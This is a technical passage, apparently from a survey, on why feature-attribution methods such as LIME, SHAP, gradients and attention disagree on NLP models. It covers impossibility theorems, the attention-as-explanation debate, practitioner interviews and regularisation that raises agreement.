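| LIME | Random subsets of features, with more weight on those close to the full input | Outputs |
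| KernelSHAP | Random subsets of features, with weights chosen to give Shapley values | Outputs |

LIME illustrates how much the neighborhood matters. Suppose that it removes words from the review at random, keeping each one with probability $p$, and fits a linear model to the outputs. For the three-word example, the coefficients come out as

$$(1.1 - p,\;\; 1 - p,\;\; 0.3).$$

If LIME keeps half the words on average, its weights are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, which equal the Shapley values. If it keeps nine words in ten, the weights are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and "slow" moves from last to first. As $p$, the probability of keeping each word, approaches 1, LIME's weights approach the leave-one-out scores. Two people who run LIME on the same prediction with different settings can get different answers about which word mattered most.

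Each explanation is accurate for some deletions but not others. The leave-one-out scores correctly predict the effect of any single deletion, but they predict a score of 1.3 when both synonyms are deleted, and the actual score is 0.3. The Shapley values predict that case exactly, but they also predict that deleting "dreadful" alone will lower the score to 0.8, when it only falls to 1.3. Every linear model is off by at least 0.25 on at least one of the eight possible versions of this review.

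Han and colleagues prove a general version, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well an explanation fits one neighborhood, there is another where its worst error is at least that of the best linear model over all inputs. This is because the explanation's own worst error over all inputs can't be smaller than the best linear model's, and one can choose a neighborhood that contains the input where that error occurs. This second neighborhood may not matter to anyone, and the bound is zero if the model being explained is itself linear.

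But even a linear model can produce one kind of disagreement. For $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ at $x = (1, 3)$, the gradient is (2, 1), while the inputs contribute 2 and 3 to the output. The gradient measures the output's sensitivity to each input. Gradient times input measures each input's contribution, as do Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out when their reference is zero. Han and colleagues found the same division in neural networks that predicted life expectancy from 20 numerical features. The plain gradient and a smoothed version gave similar scores. The other methods they compared, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, formed a second cluster.

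The same split appeared when they tested which methods best identify unimportant features. The second cluster did better when they set the lowest-ranked features to zero, and the gradients did better when they added random noise to those features. A test that perturbs the input does so within a particular neighborhood, so it favors methods that use a similar one.

The account does not cover every method Neely and colleagues compared, since DeepLIFT is not a local approximation in this sense. Han and colleagues also conclude that none of the eight methods suits general discrete data. Text is discrete, but treating each word as either present or absent makes it binary, and for binary data they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or leave-one-out. That treatment does not account for replacing one word with another.

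### Approximation error

In practice, most of these scores are estimates. Neely and colleagues used 1,000 masked versions of each text for LIME. If each version kept about half the words and the linear model missed the true output by about 0.2 on average, each coefficient would have a standard error of roughly $0.2 / (0.5\sqrt{1000}) \approx 0.013$. A word that shifts the probability by 0.3 has an effect much larger than this error, but words with effects of less than 0.01 are ranked more or less at random. Most words in a review probably have effects this small.

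More samples reduce such noise but do not remove every error. Grad-SHAP with one reference input is Integrated Gradients, which equals the Shapley value for the three-word model but not in general. For $f = a^2 b + 0.4c$ at $a = b = c = 1$, both methods give $c$ a score of 0.4. The Shapley value splits the rest evenly, with 0.5 each to $a$ and $b$, but Integrated Gradients gives 0.67 to $a$ and 0.33 to $b$, which ranks $c$ above $b$. Grad-SHAP would converge on the Integrated Gradients scores however many samples it used. Deep-SHAP has different systematic errors, which come from DeepLIFT's rules for passing scores backward through a network. Such errors are one reason two approximations of the same quantity can correlate as weakly as Neely and colleagues found, with an average of 0.28 across their two models.

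### Preferences for positions and words

Some methods also tend to favor certain positions or words regardless of the text. Kamp and colleagues looked for such preferences in the classifiers they had trained on meaningless 20-token sequences with random labels. The classifiers performed at chance. For each attribution method, they recorded the position of the top-scoring token and measured how far the distribution of positions was from uniform, on a scale from 0 to 1. For BERT, the distance on the three artificial datasets was between 0.39 and 0.53 with the plain gradient and between 0.15 and 0.24 with LIME.

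The plain gradient had the strongest position preference in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. On ModernBERT, its preference ranged from 0.05 on one dataset to 0.66 on another, so the preference depends on the model and the data as well as the method. Models that had learned a real task showed milder preferences. Kamp and colleagues trained classifiers to detect causal statements and gave them three sentences at a time, in every possible order. On BERT, the top-scoring token was somewhat more likely to be in the last sentence than in either of the others, especially when the text contained no causal statement.

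They also found that the method whose preferences differed most from the others' was usually the most biased. This held in all six artificial cases for positions and in four for word types. They cautiously suggest that an outlier among methods may be less reliable. But if most methods spread their top scores fairly evenly, a method far from an even spread will also be far from the others, so the pattern partly follows from how bias is measured. A strong preference is also not necessarily an error, because a network trained on random labels still responds to its input, and its output may really be most sensitive to the first token. The experiment does show that methods can have different preferences on the same trained model, which lowers their agreement even when nothing in the text predicts the label.

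### When a disagreement is evidence about the model

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to five choices that are fixed before a method is applied to a model: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference input, the path between the reference and the actual input, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule for passing scores back through the network. They consider the question of which of two explanations is correct usually badly posed, because it amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. On this account, disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if the methods share these choices. Otherwise it may reflect only the difference in assumptions.

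In the three-word example, the Shapley value and leave-one-out use the same reference and differ by 0.5 for each synonym and by 0 for "slow". By Herbinger and colleagues' theorem, that difference can only come from interactions, so it shows that the model treats the two synonyms as substitutes. This conclusion would not follow if the two methods had used different references.

The principle also narrows down the causes of the weak correlation between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on DistilBERT. Random sampling cannot explain it, and neither can the reference, because Neely and colleagues used the padding token for both methods. The remaining possible causes are the different ways the two methods distribute the same total over the tokens and any numerical error in doing so. Sarpong and Commey note that a common form of DeepLIFT converges to Integrated Gradients when the change from the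 reference is small, but replacing a whole sentence with padding is a large change.

Some questions do have a correct answer, such as what the model would predict without "dreadful". Leave-one-out gives that answer by definition, because it deletes the word and runs the model again.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about how much one can learn from a score about the model's behavior near the input. Writers on the disagreement problem often cite this theorem. Sarpong and Commey, for example, take it to show that disagreement among methods is mathematically unavoidable, although the theorem is not about disagreement.

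It applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the reference. It is linear if, in a model without interactions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own part of the model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. Now suppose that a user knows a feature's score and wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model near the input, for instance that raising the feature raises the output or that it lowers it. For any decision rule based on the scores,

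$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case chances of being right under each hypothesis. No rule is guaranteed to do better than a coin flip, which achieves 0.5 on both.

Two models with one input each show why correctly computed attributions can differ. Let the reference be 0 and the input 1, and let both models output 0 at both points. In one model, the output dips to −0.2 at 0.8 and then rises steadily through 0 at the input. In the other, it climbs to 0.2 at 0.8 and then falls steadily through 0 at the input. The slopes at the input are 1 and −1, but any complete method must give both models a score of 0 because their output is the same at the reference and the input. The general proof works in the same way. The score depends on the model's behavior all the way back to the reference, so one can adjust the model far from the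 input to produce any score without changing its behavior near the input.

This requires a reference at least partly outside the neighborhood and a class of models, such as neural networks, rich enough to allow these adjustments. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always be used to determine whether the model responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature.

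This theorem is about two models that get the same score, which is a different problem from two methods disagreeing about one model. The proof constructs models for which every complete and linear method gives a particular feature the same score. SHAP and Integrated Gradients therefore agree exactly about that feature, but the score still doesn't show how the model behaves nearby, so the theorem is, if anything, a reason not to trust agreement between methods.

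The theorem also describes the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks than on the models in the proof. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets of tables or images. They tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing on both questions. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but no method did better on images.

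*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a related conclusion, that an explanation of a single prediction reveals nothing definite about a model unless one can assume that the model is simple or the explanation stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can rely on different members of a correlated group. This problem comes from choosing among models, and it would remain if everyone used the same attribution method.

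### Attention flow as a Shapley value

Attention flow treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes. It correlated only weakly with Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that it is a Shapley value too. But a Shapley value is defined for a particular game, with players and a payoff. In the attention flow game, the players are the positions in one layer, such as the input tokens, and the payoff is the total flow that reaches the top of the network. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky compute the maximum flow once, for the whole network. They reason that blocking one position leaves the flow through the others in its layer unchanged, because positions in the same layer have no pipes between them. A token would then add its own outflow to every coalition it joins, so its Shapley value, which averages what it adds over all orders of joining, would equal that outflow.

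Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, point out that tokens in the same layer can still compete for capacity further along. This happens in the two-token network that illustrated attention rollout earlier. The connections into the top position have capacities of 0.7 and 0.3, so at most 1 can flow through in total. Alone, the first token could supply all of it and the second could supply 0.6. Adding the second token to the first doesn't increase the flow. The Shapley values of the game are therefore 0.7 and 0.3, but a maximum flow can assign the first token anything from 0.4 to 1. Which token ranks higher therefore depends on which maximum flow the algorithm finds.

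Metzger and colleagues repair the result by computing a separate maximum flow for each token, which gives 1 and 0.6 here, and defining a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. Each token's flow is then its Shapley value. They call this correspondence trivial, and it is, because any list of numbers gives the Shapley values of the game in which a coalition's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers. The same construction works for raw attention weights and leave-one-out scores, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's further claim that these are not the Shapley values of any game, except in degenerate cases, is too strong.

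The SHAP methods use a different payoff, the model's output. If the flow ends at the classification token, the total flow is 1 for every text, however confident the prediction, because the attention weights into that position add up to 1. A token can also carry a large share of the flow without affecting the prediction if the vectors that attention passes along from it contain nothing that the final layer uses. Attention flow would give such a token a high score, while exact Shapley values of the output would give it zero.

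## What disagreement among methods implies about attention

Using gradients and leave-one-out to judge attention assumes that a prediction has a true ranking of its input tokens by importance and that both methods come close to it. The disagreement among attribution methods casts doubt on both assumptions. Researchers differ over which one to give up, and so over what the correlations imply about attention.

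### Accepting the test

Jain and Wallace credited gradients and leave-one-out with "face validity", though they did not treat either as ground truth. They thought the weak correlations between these measures and attention should worry anyone who hoped to use attention as an explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted this test but objected to the search for different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction. They argued that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false, because attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation".

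The same reply would work against the correlation test, since a gradient ranking is also just another explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not use it that way. They used it only to defend attention as a plausible account of a prediction, and they agreed that alternative weights should give pause to anyone looking for the one faithful account.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the attention weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a simple network that processes each word without its context, and compared different ways of weighting the words. On the diabetes summaries, the network's F1 score was 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 when it learned its own weights, and 0.753 with fixed weights copied from the LSTM's attention. On IMDB, the scores were 0.863, 0.888 and 0.905. They concluded that the LSTM's weights contain information about word importance that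 does not depend on the model.

This is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that the LSTM relied on the words with large weights, because a word can be informative about the label without having driven this model's prediction. The LSTM had also processed the whole text before it assigned the weights, so they could partly reflect its prediction, for instance by favoring negative words in a review it had already classified as negative. In a later summary, *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) cautioned against a one-size-fits-all view of attention because their results varied by task and dataset.

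### Rejecting the test

Neely and colleagues argued that if correlation with other methods did measure quality, their results would mean that at most one of the methods could be near the ideal ranking, and that the others could not explain the transformer.

A short calculation supports the first part. Take two methods, A and B, and a true ranking, all without ties. Whenever A and B order two tokens differently, one of them must be wrong. The share of pairs on which they differ therefore can't be larger than their two error rates added together. In terms of Kendall's tau,

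$$\tau_{AB} \ge \tau_A + \tau_B - 1,$$

where $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ are the two methods' correlations with the true ranking. The average correlation between unrelated methods on DistilBERT is 0.11. If two methods agree only that well, $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ add up to at most 1.11, so they cannot both be above 0.56.

The test implies that most attribution methods explain DistilBERT badly, which Neely and colleagues took as a reason to reject it. But that conclusion isn't absurd, and someone who trusts the test could accept it. The case against the test therefore depends on their further argument that there may be no single ideal ranking because many different rankings are equally faithful.

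Even if there is one true ranking, the test needs a good standard. Chaszczewicz points out in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) that looking for a high correlation with another method implicitly assumes that this method is nearly ideal. In Jain and Wallace's LSTM models, attention and gradients had an average tau of about 0.34. The table applies the same inequality to this value to show how the highest correlation attention could have with the truth depends on the accuracy of the gradient ranking.

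| Gradient ranking's tau with the truth | Highest possible tau for attention |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 0.34 | 1.00 |

If the gradient ranking is nearly perfect, its low correlation with the attention ranking means that attention must be poor. But if the gradient ranking has a tau of only 0.5 with the truth, attention could still be very accurate. The correlation alone therefore refutes attention only for someone who already trusts gradients a great deal, and Jain and Wallace declined to trust them that much.

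### One true ranking or many

Jukić and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the disagreement. They argue that a single trained model can have only one ranking of feature importance for a decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful, and perhaps both. They accept that a prediction may have many plausible explanations, but hold that only one can be faithful.

The argument works for some models. One example is a model that scores a review as $1.1a + b + 0.3c$, where each letter is 1 if a particular word is present and 0 if it is absent. For a review with all three words, the gradient, leave-one-out, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients all give 1.1, 1 and 0.3, as long as they use an empty review as the reference. Any method that ranked the words differently would be wrong about their effects on the score.

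Adding the interaction $-ab$ changes that. Leave-one-out then ranks the mild word "slow" first, the Shapley value ranks it last, and both are correct. Even the full set of a trained model's outputs determines a ranking only after someone has decided what "importance" means. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that explanations based on feature scores still have no gold-standard formal definition.

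One of Jukić and colleagues' own findings fits poorly with a single ranking. The methods agreed more on ambiguous texts, which the model classified correctly after two or three of five rounds of training, than on easy texts, which it classified correctly after all five. The researchers had expected the most agreement on easy texts. On the subjectivity dataset, the average Pearson correlation was 0.48 for ambiguous texts and 0.28 for easy ones.

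They suggest that easy texts contain plenty of corroborating evidence, so small changes barely affect the prediction and the methods have little to measure. That may be right, but such evidence also makes words redundant, and redundancy makes leave-one-out and the Shapley value give different correct answers. Low agreement on easy texts could therefore come from poor measurement, different definitions of importance, or both.

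Jukić and colleagues' argument is sound only for methods that estimate the same quantity, such as Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which both approximate Shapley values. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value measure different quantities, so the argument fails for them.

Attention is an unusual case because an attention weight is not defined as a measure of any particular effect on the output. People decide what it measures when they read the heatmap. If someone takes a large weight to mean that deleting the word would change the prediction a lot, leave-one-out is the correct standard by definition, and the 2019 correlations show that attention is a poor guide to it in LSTM models. The later disagreement among methods does not change that conclusion, which is much narrower than the conclusion that attention explains nothing.

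### What agreement could prove

Agreement can be informative even when no method is a reliable standard, provided the methods make their mistakes independently. Suppose there is one true set of importance scores $T$, and that each method's scores are a mixture of the truth and an error:

$$A = r_A T + \sqrt{1 - r_A^2}\; e_A.$$

All the variables have mean 0 and variance 1, and the error $e_A$ is unrelated to $T$, so $r_A$ is method A's correlation with the truth. If the errors of two methods are also unrelated to each other, then

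$$\mathrm{corr}(A, B) = r_A\, r_B.$$

Two methods that each correlate with the truth at 0.6 will correlate with each other at only 0.36 if their errors are uncorrelated. Methods therefore usually agree with each other less than they agree with the truth, and a weak correlation between two methods is compatible with both being moderately accurate.

Suppose the five methods that Neely and colleagues compared with attention each have correlation $r$ with the truth, and attention has correlation $a$. The five methods should then have correlation $r^2$ with one another and $a r$ with attention. Treating the average taus as if they were these correlations gives the following.

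| Model | The five methods with one another | Attention with the five methods | Implied $r$ for the five methods | Implied $a$ for attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| DistilBERT | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

On the LSTM, this calculation supports the 2019 conclusion, since attention comes out much less accurate than the other methods. On DistilBERT, attention comes out more accurate, although its correlation with the other methods is about the same as on the LSTM. An accurate method will correlate weakly with inaccurate ones, so a weak correlation cannot show whether attention or the other methods are inaccurate.

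These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of how faithful attention is. The product rule holds for Pearson correlations but not for tau. On the LSTM, converting the taus with the formula for normally distributed scores gives 0.79 for the five methods and 0.36 for attention. On DistilBERT, it gives 0.41 and 0.62. The conversion doesn't change the order in either model.

The assumption of independent errors is a bigger problem, and the published correlations allow a partial check. With any two comparison methods B and C, the model implies that

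$$a^2 = \frac{\mathrm{corr}(\text{attention}, B)\;\mathrm{corr}(\text{attention}, C)}{\mathrm{corr}(B, C)}.$$

Every choice of B and C should give the same $a$. Averaged over the five datasets, $a$ on the LSTM is 0.26 with LIME and Integrated Gradients, 0.31 with LIME and DeepLIFT, and 0.26 with Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. On DistilBERT, the same three pairs give 0.35, 0.69 and 0.49. The 0.50 for attention on DistilBERT therefore averages quite inconsistent values.

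Attribution methods that work in similar ways can make the same mistakes, so their errors may not be independent. Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, for example, are closely related. Their average tau of 0.48 on DistilBERT would imply that each correlates with the truth at 0.69 only if their errors were independent.

Methods that don't share code can still share a bias. If the errors of two methods have a correlation of $\rho$, their agreement becomes

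$$\mathrm{corr}(A,B) = r_A r_B + \rho\sqrt{(1-r_A^2)(1-r_B^2)}.$$

All five methods compare the text with versions in which filler replaces some or all of the words, but attention does not. Suppose the LSTM reacts strangely to filler, so that the five methods' errors correlate at 0.37. The methods would then agree with one another at 0.43 even if each correlated with the truth at only 0.30. If attention's errors are independent of theirs, its correlation of 0.18 with them implies that it correlates with the truth at 0.60. Under these assumptions, the same data would imply that attention is more accurate than the five methods on the LSTM, which reverses the verdict.

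The conclusion about DistilBERT is just as fragile. If attention had no relation to the truth but its errors correlated at 0.18 with those of the other methods, it would agree with them about as well as it actually does. A shared bias toward certain positions or punctuation could produce that correlation.

Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that judging methods by their agreement assumes most of them are close to the truth, which nobody can verify. They still think agreement adds credibility when researchers use it alongside other tests. The calculation suggests that agreement should add credibility only to the extent that the methods go wrong for different reasons. A match between leave-one-out and a method that uses neither gradients nor missing words would be more persuasive than a match between two gradient methods.

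### Three conclusions about attention

Writers on the dispute often conflate three claims: that the correlation test does not refute attention as an explanation, that it does not support attention as an explanation, and that attention is no worse than other methods.

On DistilBERT, the test does not refute attention, because the 2019 reasoning would count equally against LIME, Integrated Gradients and the SHAP methods. The correlations do not establish which of these methods, if any, is right. Strictly, they do not establish this on the LSTM either, since the other methods could agree because of a shared bias. But the case against attention is stronger on the LSTM, because Serrano and Smith reached a similar result by removing hidden states, without relying on agreement between methods.

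The test does not support attention either, although this gets less notice. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) cites Neely and colleagues among the studies that contradict claims that attention gives inferior explanations. But Neely and colleagues also found weak correlations between attention and other methods. They rejected the inference that a weak correlation means attention explains poorly, and they explicitly took no position on whether attention is explanation.

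Several researchers have also used agreement to evaluate changes to attention. Neely and colleagues cite Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), who trained an LSTM to keep its hidden states more distinct and reported that attention then correlated better with Integrated Gradients. Meister and colleagues (2021) found that making attention sparser lowered its agreement with other methods. Anyone who rejects the correlation test has to set aside both results. But Mohankumar and colleagues also had other evidence. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, report that erasing the representations ranked highest by Mohankumar and colleagues' attention changed the model's decisions more easily than it did with ordinary attention.

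The correlations do not establish that attention is no worse than other methods. Two methods can agree equally well with a third and differ greatly in accuracy, as the calculations for DistilBERT show. Attention may also have faults that other methods lack. In 2020, Pruthi and colleagues trained models to give little attention to certain words while still demonstrably relying on them, so the attention weights did not reveal that reliance.

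Another such fault appears under the axioms that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend, which require a score of zero for any token that never changes the output, whatever other tokens are present. Leave-one-out meets this condition, but standard attention cannot, because a softmax weight is always above zero. Attention may also rank a useless token above a useful one. Leave-one-out breaks a different rule, that the scores should add up to the total they are dividing. In the three-word review, its scores sum to 0.4, while the total is 1.4. Which fault matters more depends on the purpose, and a rank correlation between the two methods does not reveal either fault.

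The broader dispute therefore remains open. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side and concludes that the debate has neither proved nor disproved that attention is interpretable. One reason is that the correlation test cannot settle the question without a separate way of knowing which rankings are right.

### Using methods built for the purpose

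Bastings and Filippova questioned why anyone would want to use attention to explain predictions. In most of the papers they reviewed, the goal was to find the input tokens that mattered most to a prediction, and the likely user was a model developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Attribution methods address that goal directly. They usually take into account the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output, while an attention weight describes only one point in that computation.

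They did not think convenience was a good defense of attention, because computing a gradient takes one line of code in a standard library and one backward pass through the network. They also noted that if gradients are good enough to judge attention, as in the 2019 test, a developer could use the gradients and skip attention. Even in translation, where researchers first used attention weights to inspect a model, Ding, Xu and Koehn had found in 2019 that attribution methods aligned words between the two languages better than attention did.

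Neely and colleagues' results, published a year later, weaken this advice. A developer who gives up attention must still choose a replacement, and on DistilBERT the candidates' token rankings differ from one another almost as much as random orderings would. Bastings and Filippova endorsed no particular method, so their argument does not help with that choice. They also acknowledged that some attribution methods are unreliable, so a method built to measure importance may still measure it poorly.

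Their argument is stronger in a narrower form. They distinguish the output's sensitivity to a word from the word's contribution to the prediction, which they call saliency. A developer who knows which of the two they want to measure can pick a method designed to measure it, then check how accurately the method computes it. Nobody has given a comparable definition of what an attention weight measures about the output.

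Bastings and Filippova still consider it a legitimate research goal to find out what attention heads do inside a model. The standard may also be different for other users. Bastings and Filippova cite a 2019 study by Strout and colleagues in which attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster than random or ordinary attention did.

### Checks against human intuition

Neely and colleagues changed their advice between their two papers. In 2021, they told practitioners to replace agreement with diagnostic tests of each method. In 2022, they suggested trying several explanation methods and having people check whether the results match human intuition for the task, possibly alongside the diagnostic tests.

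One objection to checking explanations against human intuition is that this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter give the example of a system that predicts rain because it has learned to rely on the anger of a thunder god. An explanation that mentions air pressure would match human intuition, but only one that mentions the god would be faithful. A check against intuition would reject the faithful explanation, which is the one the system's designer most needs to see.

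The check also uses agreement as evaluation, with human rankings as the standard instead of gradient-based ones. Neely and colleagues had already pointed out that people may not know how to rank most of the words in a text. It is hard to see why human rankings should be a better standard for a model's reasoning than the gradient-based rankings they had just rejected.

Their suggestion makes more sense in the setting they describe, where a model removes a social media post for misinformation and a moderator reviews the user's appeal. Highlighting the questionable passage saves the moderator from searching the whole post, even if the model relied on something else. But if the moderator wants to know whether the model removed the post for a bad reason, plausible highlights can hide the answer.

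Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a better use of human judgment, which is to measure whether explanations help people do a specific task rather than whether people find them plausible, satisfying or faithful. That could mean counting how many appeals the moderator decides correctly with and without the highlights. Current practice is far from this. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% said they had compared explanations with expert knowledge, and only 12% had run user studies.

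Better decisions would not prove that the highlights are faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of content words and punctuation marks showed. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that faithfulness may be unnecessary when a user only needs to decide whether to rely on an output. But the argument over attention has been about what the model did, which has to be tested on the model itself, however intuitive or useful the highlights are.

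## The disagreement problem in practice and attempts to reduce it

Data scientists who use attribution methods at work also get conflicting explanations, and few of them test the explanations against the model. Krishna and colleagues named such conflicts the disagreement problem in a 2022 paper (final version 2024). They interviewed data scientists, measured how much six methods agree on tables, text and images, and asked people to choose between conflicting explanations. Other researchers have since tried to increase agreement by changing the model, the explanations or the features that receive scores. Higher agreement is only useful if the explanations are also more faithful, and few of these researchers have tested whether they are.

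### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 people at three US technology and finance companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME, SHAP or gradients in their daily work. Of the 25, 22 (88%) almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers recruited through the companies' explainability groups and mailing lists, so the percentages describe people with a special interest in explanations rather than data scientists in general.

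Twenty-one of the interviewees considered the set of top features the most critical information, and they typically looked at five to ten features. Nineteen counted opposite signs as a disagreement, 18 counted a different order among the top features, and 16 counted a different order between particular features of interest, such as salary and credit score. The 2019 test used Kendall's tau over all the tokens, which measures agreement across a full ranking that these users rarely look at.

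Disagreement between explanations can also determine whether someone relies on the model. One interviewee had seen a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted toward denial in one explanation and against denial in another. The interviewee would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation.

### Agreement on tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They did not include attention. For an LSTM that classified AG News texts, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. LIME had an average Spearman correlation of 0.27 with the other methods, and KernelSHAP had 0.11. The gradient-based methods agreed better with one another.

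For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or individual pixels. Krishna and colleagues used an existing image classifier, ResNet-18, and divided each picture into regions along the outlines of objects. LIME and KernelSHAP ranked these regions similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90, and put 93% of pairs of regions in the same order. Gradient-based methods scored individual pixels, and the correlation between two of them, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, was 0.001.

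Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement may depend on the size of the units. That is plausible, but their comparison changed the methods along with the units. LIME and KernelSHAP are similar methods, since both hide random sets of regions and fit a linear model to the outputs. A typical picture has only a few regions, so both methods have few coefficients to estimate.

On the criminal defendant data, the plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. This is the split between sensitivity and contribution that Han and colleagues found. Disagreement was similar or stronger for a neural network than for logistic regression. The number of features seemed to matter less. Across four datasets with 7 to 128 features, Krishna and colleagues saw no drastic change in disagreement, except that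 LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the largest.

### How people choose between explanations

For the user study, Krishna and colleagues recruited 13 academics and 12 people from industry, including 12 of the earlier interviewees. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for a network's predictions about criminal defendants. Each pair showed the scores that two methods assigned to all seven features. The participants judged how much the two explanations agreed and, unless they saw complete agreement, said which one they would rely on.

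In 68% of the responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers selected the examples, so this figure does not estimate how often methods disagree in practice. They also describe the selection inconsistently. In the main text, they report choosing examples with high disagreement, but in an appendix, they report choosing those with the highest rank correlation.

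When participants had to choose, they answered "it depends" 38% of the time. They picked KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it, and gradient times input in 7%. Most of the explanations they gave for their choices did not involve testing what the network did. About a third cited a method's theory or how recent it was, another third said that one result matched their intuition better, and 23% said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

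One participant observed that gradient times input gave importance only to age and race, which could be a sign of biased data. If the network did rely on age and race, an explanation that highlighted the number of prior crimes would have looked more sensible and hidden the problem.

The researchers also asked about daily work, and 14 of the 19 people who answered had encountered disagreements. Seven of the 14 resolved them with a favorite method or a rule of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and two used a measure such as fidelity to the model. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of respondents used ad hoc heuristics or were unsure what to do, but that is 12 of 14 people.

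### Making the hidden states more distinct

Jukić and colleagues tried to reduce disagreement by changing how the model learns. In a recurrent network, the hidden states at different positions often become very similar, because each carries information about the whole text. The researchers suspected that this similarity makes it hard for any method to trace importance back to single words, so they added one of two penalties, conicity or tying, to the training loss. Mohankumar and colleagues introduced conicity in 2020, and Tutek and Šnajder introduced tying the same year, both to make attention more faithful.

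Conicity is the average cosine similarity between each hidden state $h_t$ and the mean $\bar h$ of all the hidden states in the text. Tying is the average squared distance between each hidden state and the embedding $e_t$ of the word at its position:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \cos(h_t, \bar h), \qquad \text{tying} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2.$$

For example, the hidden states (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) point in similar directions and have a conicity of 0.95. If the second state moves to (0, 1), conicity falls to 0.71. Training with the conicity penalty therefore spreads the hidden states apart, while the tying penalty keeps each one close to its own word.

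The table gives the average agreement among DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP. Each cell lists Kendall's tau first and Pearson's $r$ second.

| Model and dataset | No penalty | Conicity | Tying |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, SUBJ | 0.52 / 0.66 | 0.48 / 0.70 | 0.65 / 0.88 |
| LSTM, SST | 0.50 / 0.65 | 0.67 / 0.90 | 0.68 / 0.86 |
| LSTM, TREC | 0.37 / 0.52 | 0.77 / 0.98 | 0.68 / 0.93 |
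| LSTM, IMDB | 0.47 / 0.72 | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.80 |
| DistilBERT, SUBJ | 0.18 / 0.31 | 0.28 / 0.48 | 0.36 / 0.57 |
| DistilBERT, SST | 0.15 / 0.28 | 0.15 / 0.27 | 0.33 / 0.60 |
| DistilBERT, TREC | 0.18 / 0.35 | 0.17 / 0.34 | 0.28 / 0.53 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.18 / 0.36 | 0.20 / 0.42 | 0.24 / 0.51 |

Tying raised agreement in every case. Conicity had mixed effects. It produced the largest gain of all for the LSTM on TREC, but almost no change for DistilBERT on two of the four datasets. Even with tying, the average tau for DistilBERT rose only from 0.17 to 0.30, so two methods typically ordered about 65% of token pairs the same way.

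Accuracy fell only slightly, partly because Jukić and colleagues used the strongest penalty that kept the F1 score on validation data within three points of the ordinary model's. On the test data, F1 fell by at most three points, and on IMDB tying raised DistilBERT's score from 0.86 to 0.88.

They did not test whether the explanations became more faithful, but made an indirect case based on earlier experiments. Those experiments had found that both penalties make attention more faithful, so unfaithful attention and disagreement among the other methods probably have a common cause.

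Agreement could also rise without any method becoming more accurate. With perfect tying, each hidden state would depend only on its own word, as in Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder. Words could then interact only where attention and the final layer combine them. With fewer interactions, different definitions of importance would give more similar scores. On DistilBERT, the tying penalty also made predictions less confident, so the model's outputs may have been less saturated.

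Either change would make the model easier to explain, which helps people who can choose how to train it but not those who need to explain an existing model. Training with the penalty produces a different model, so if two methods disagree about a prediction of the ordinary DistilBERT, their agreement on the retrained version doesn't show which of them was right.

### Training for consensus

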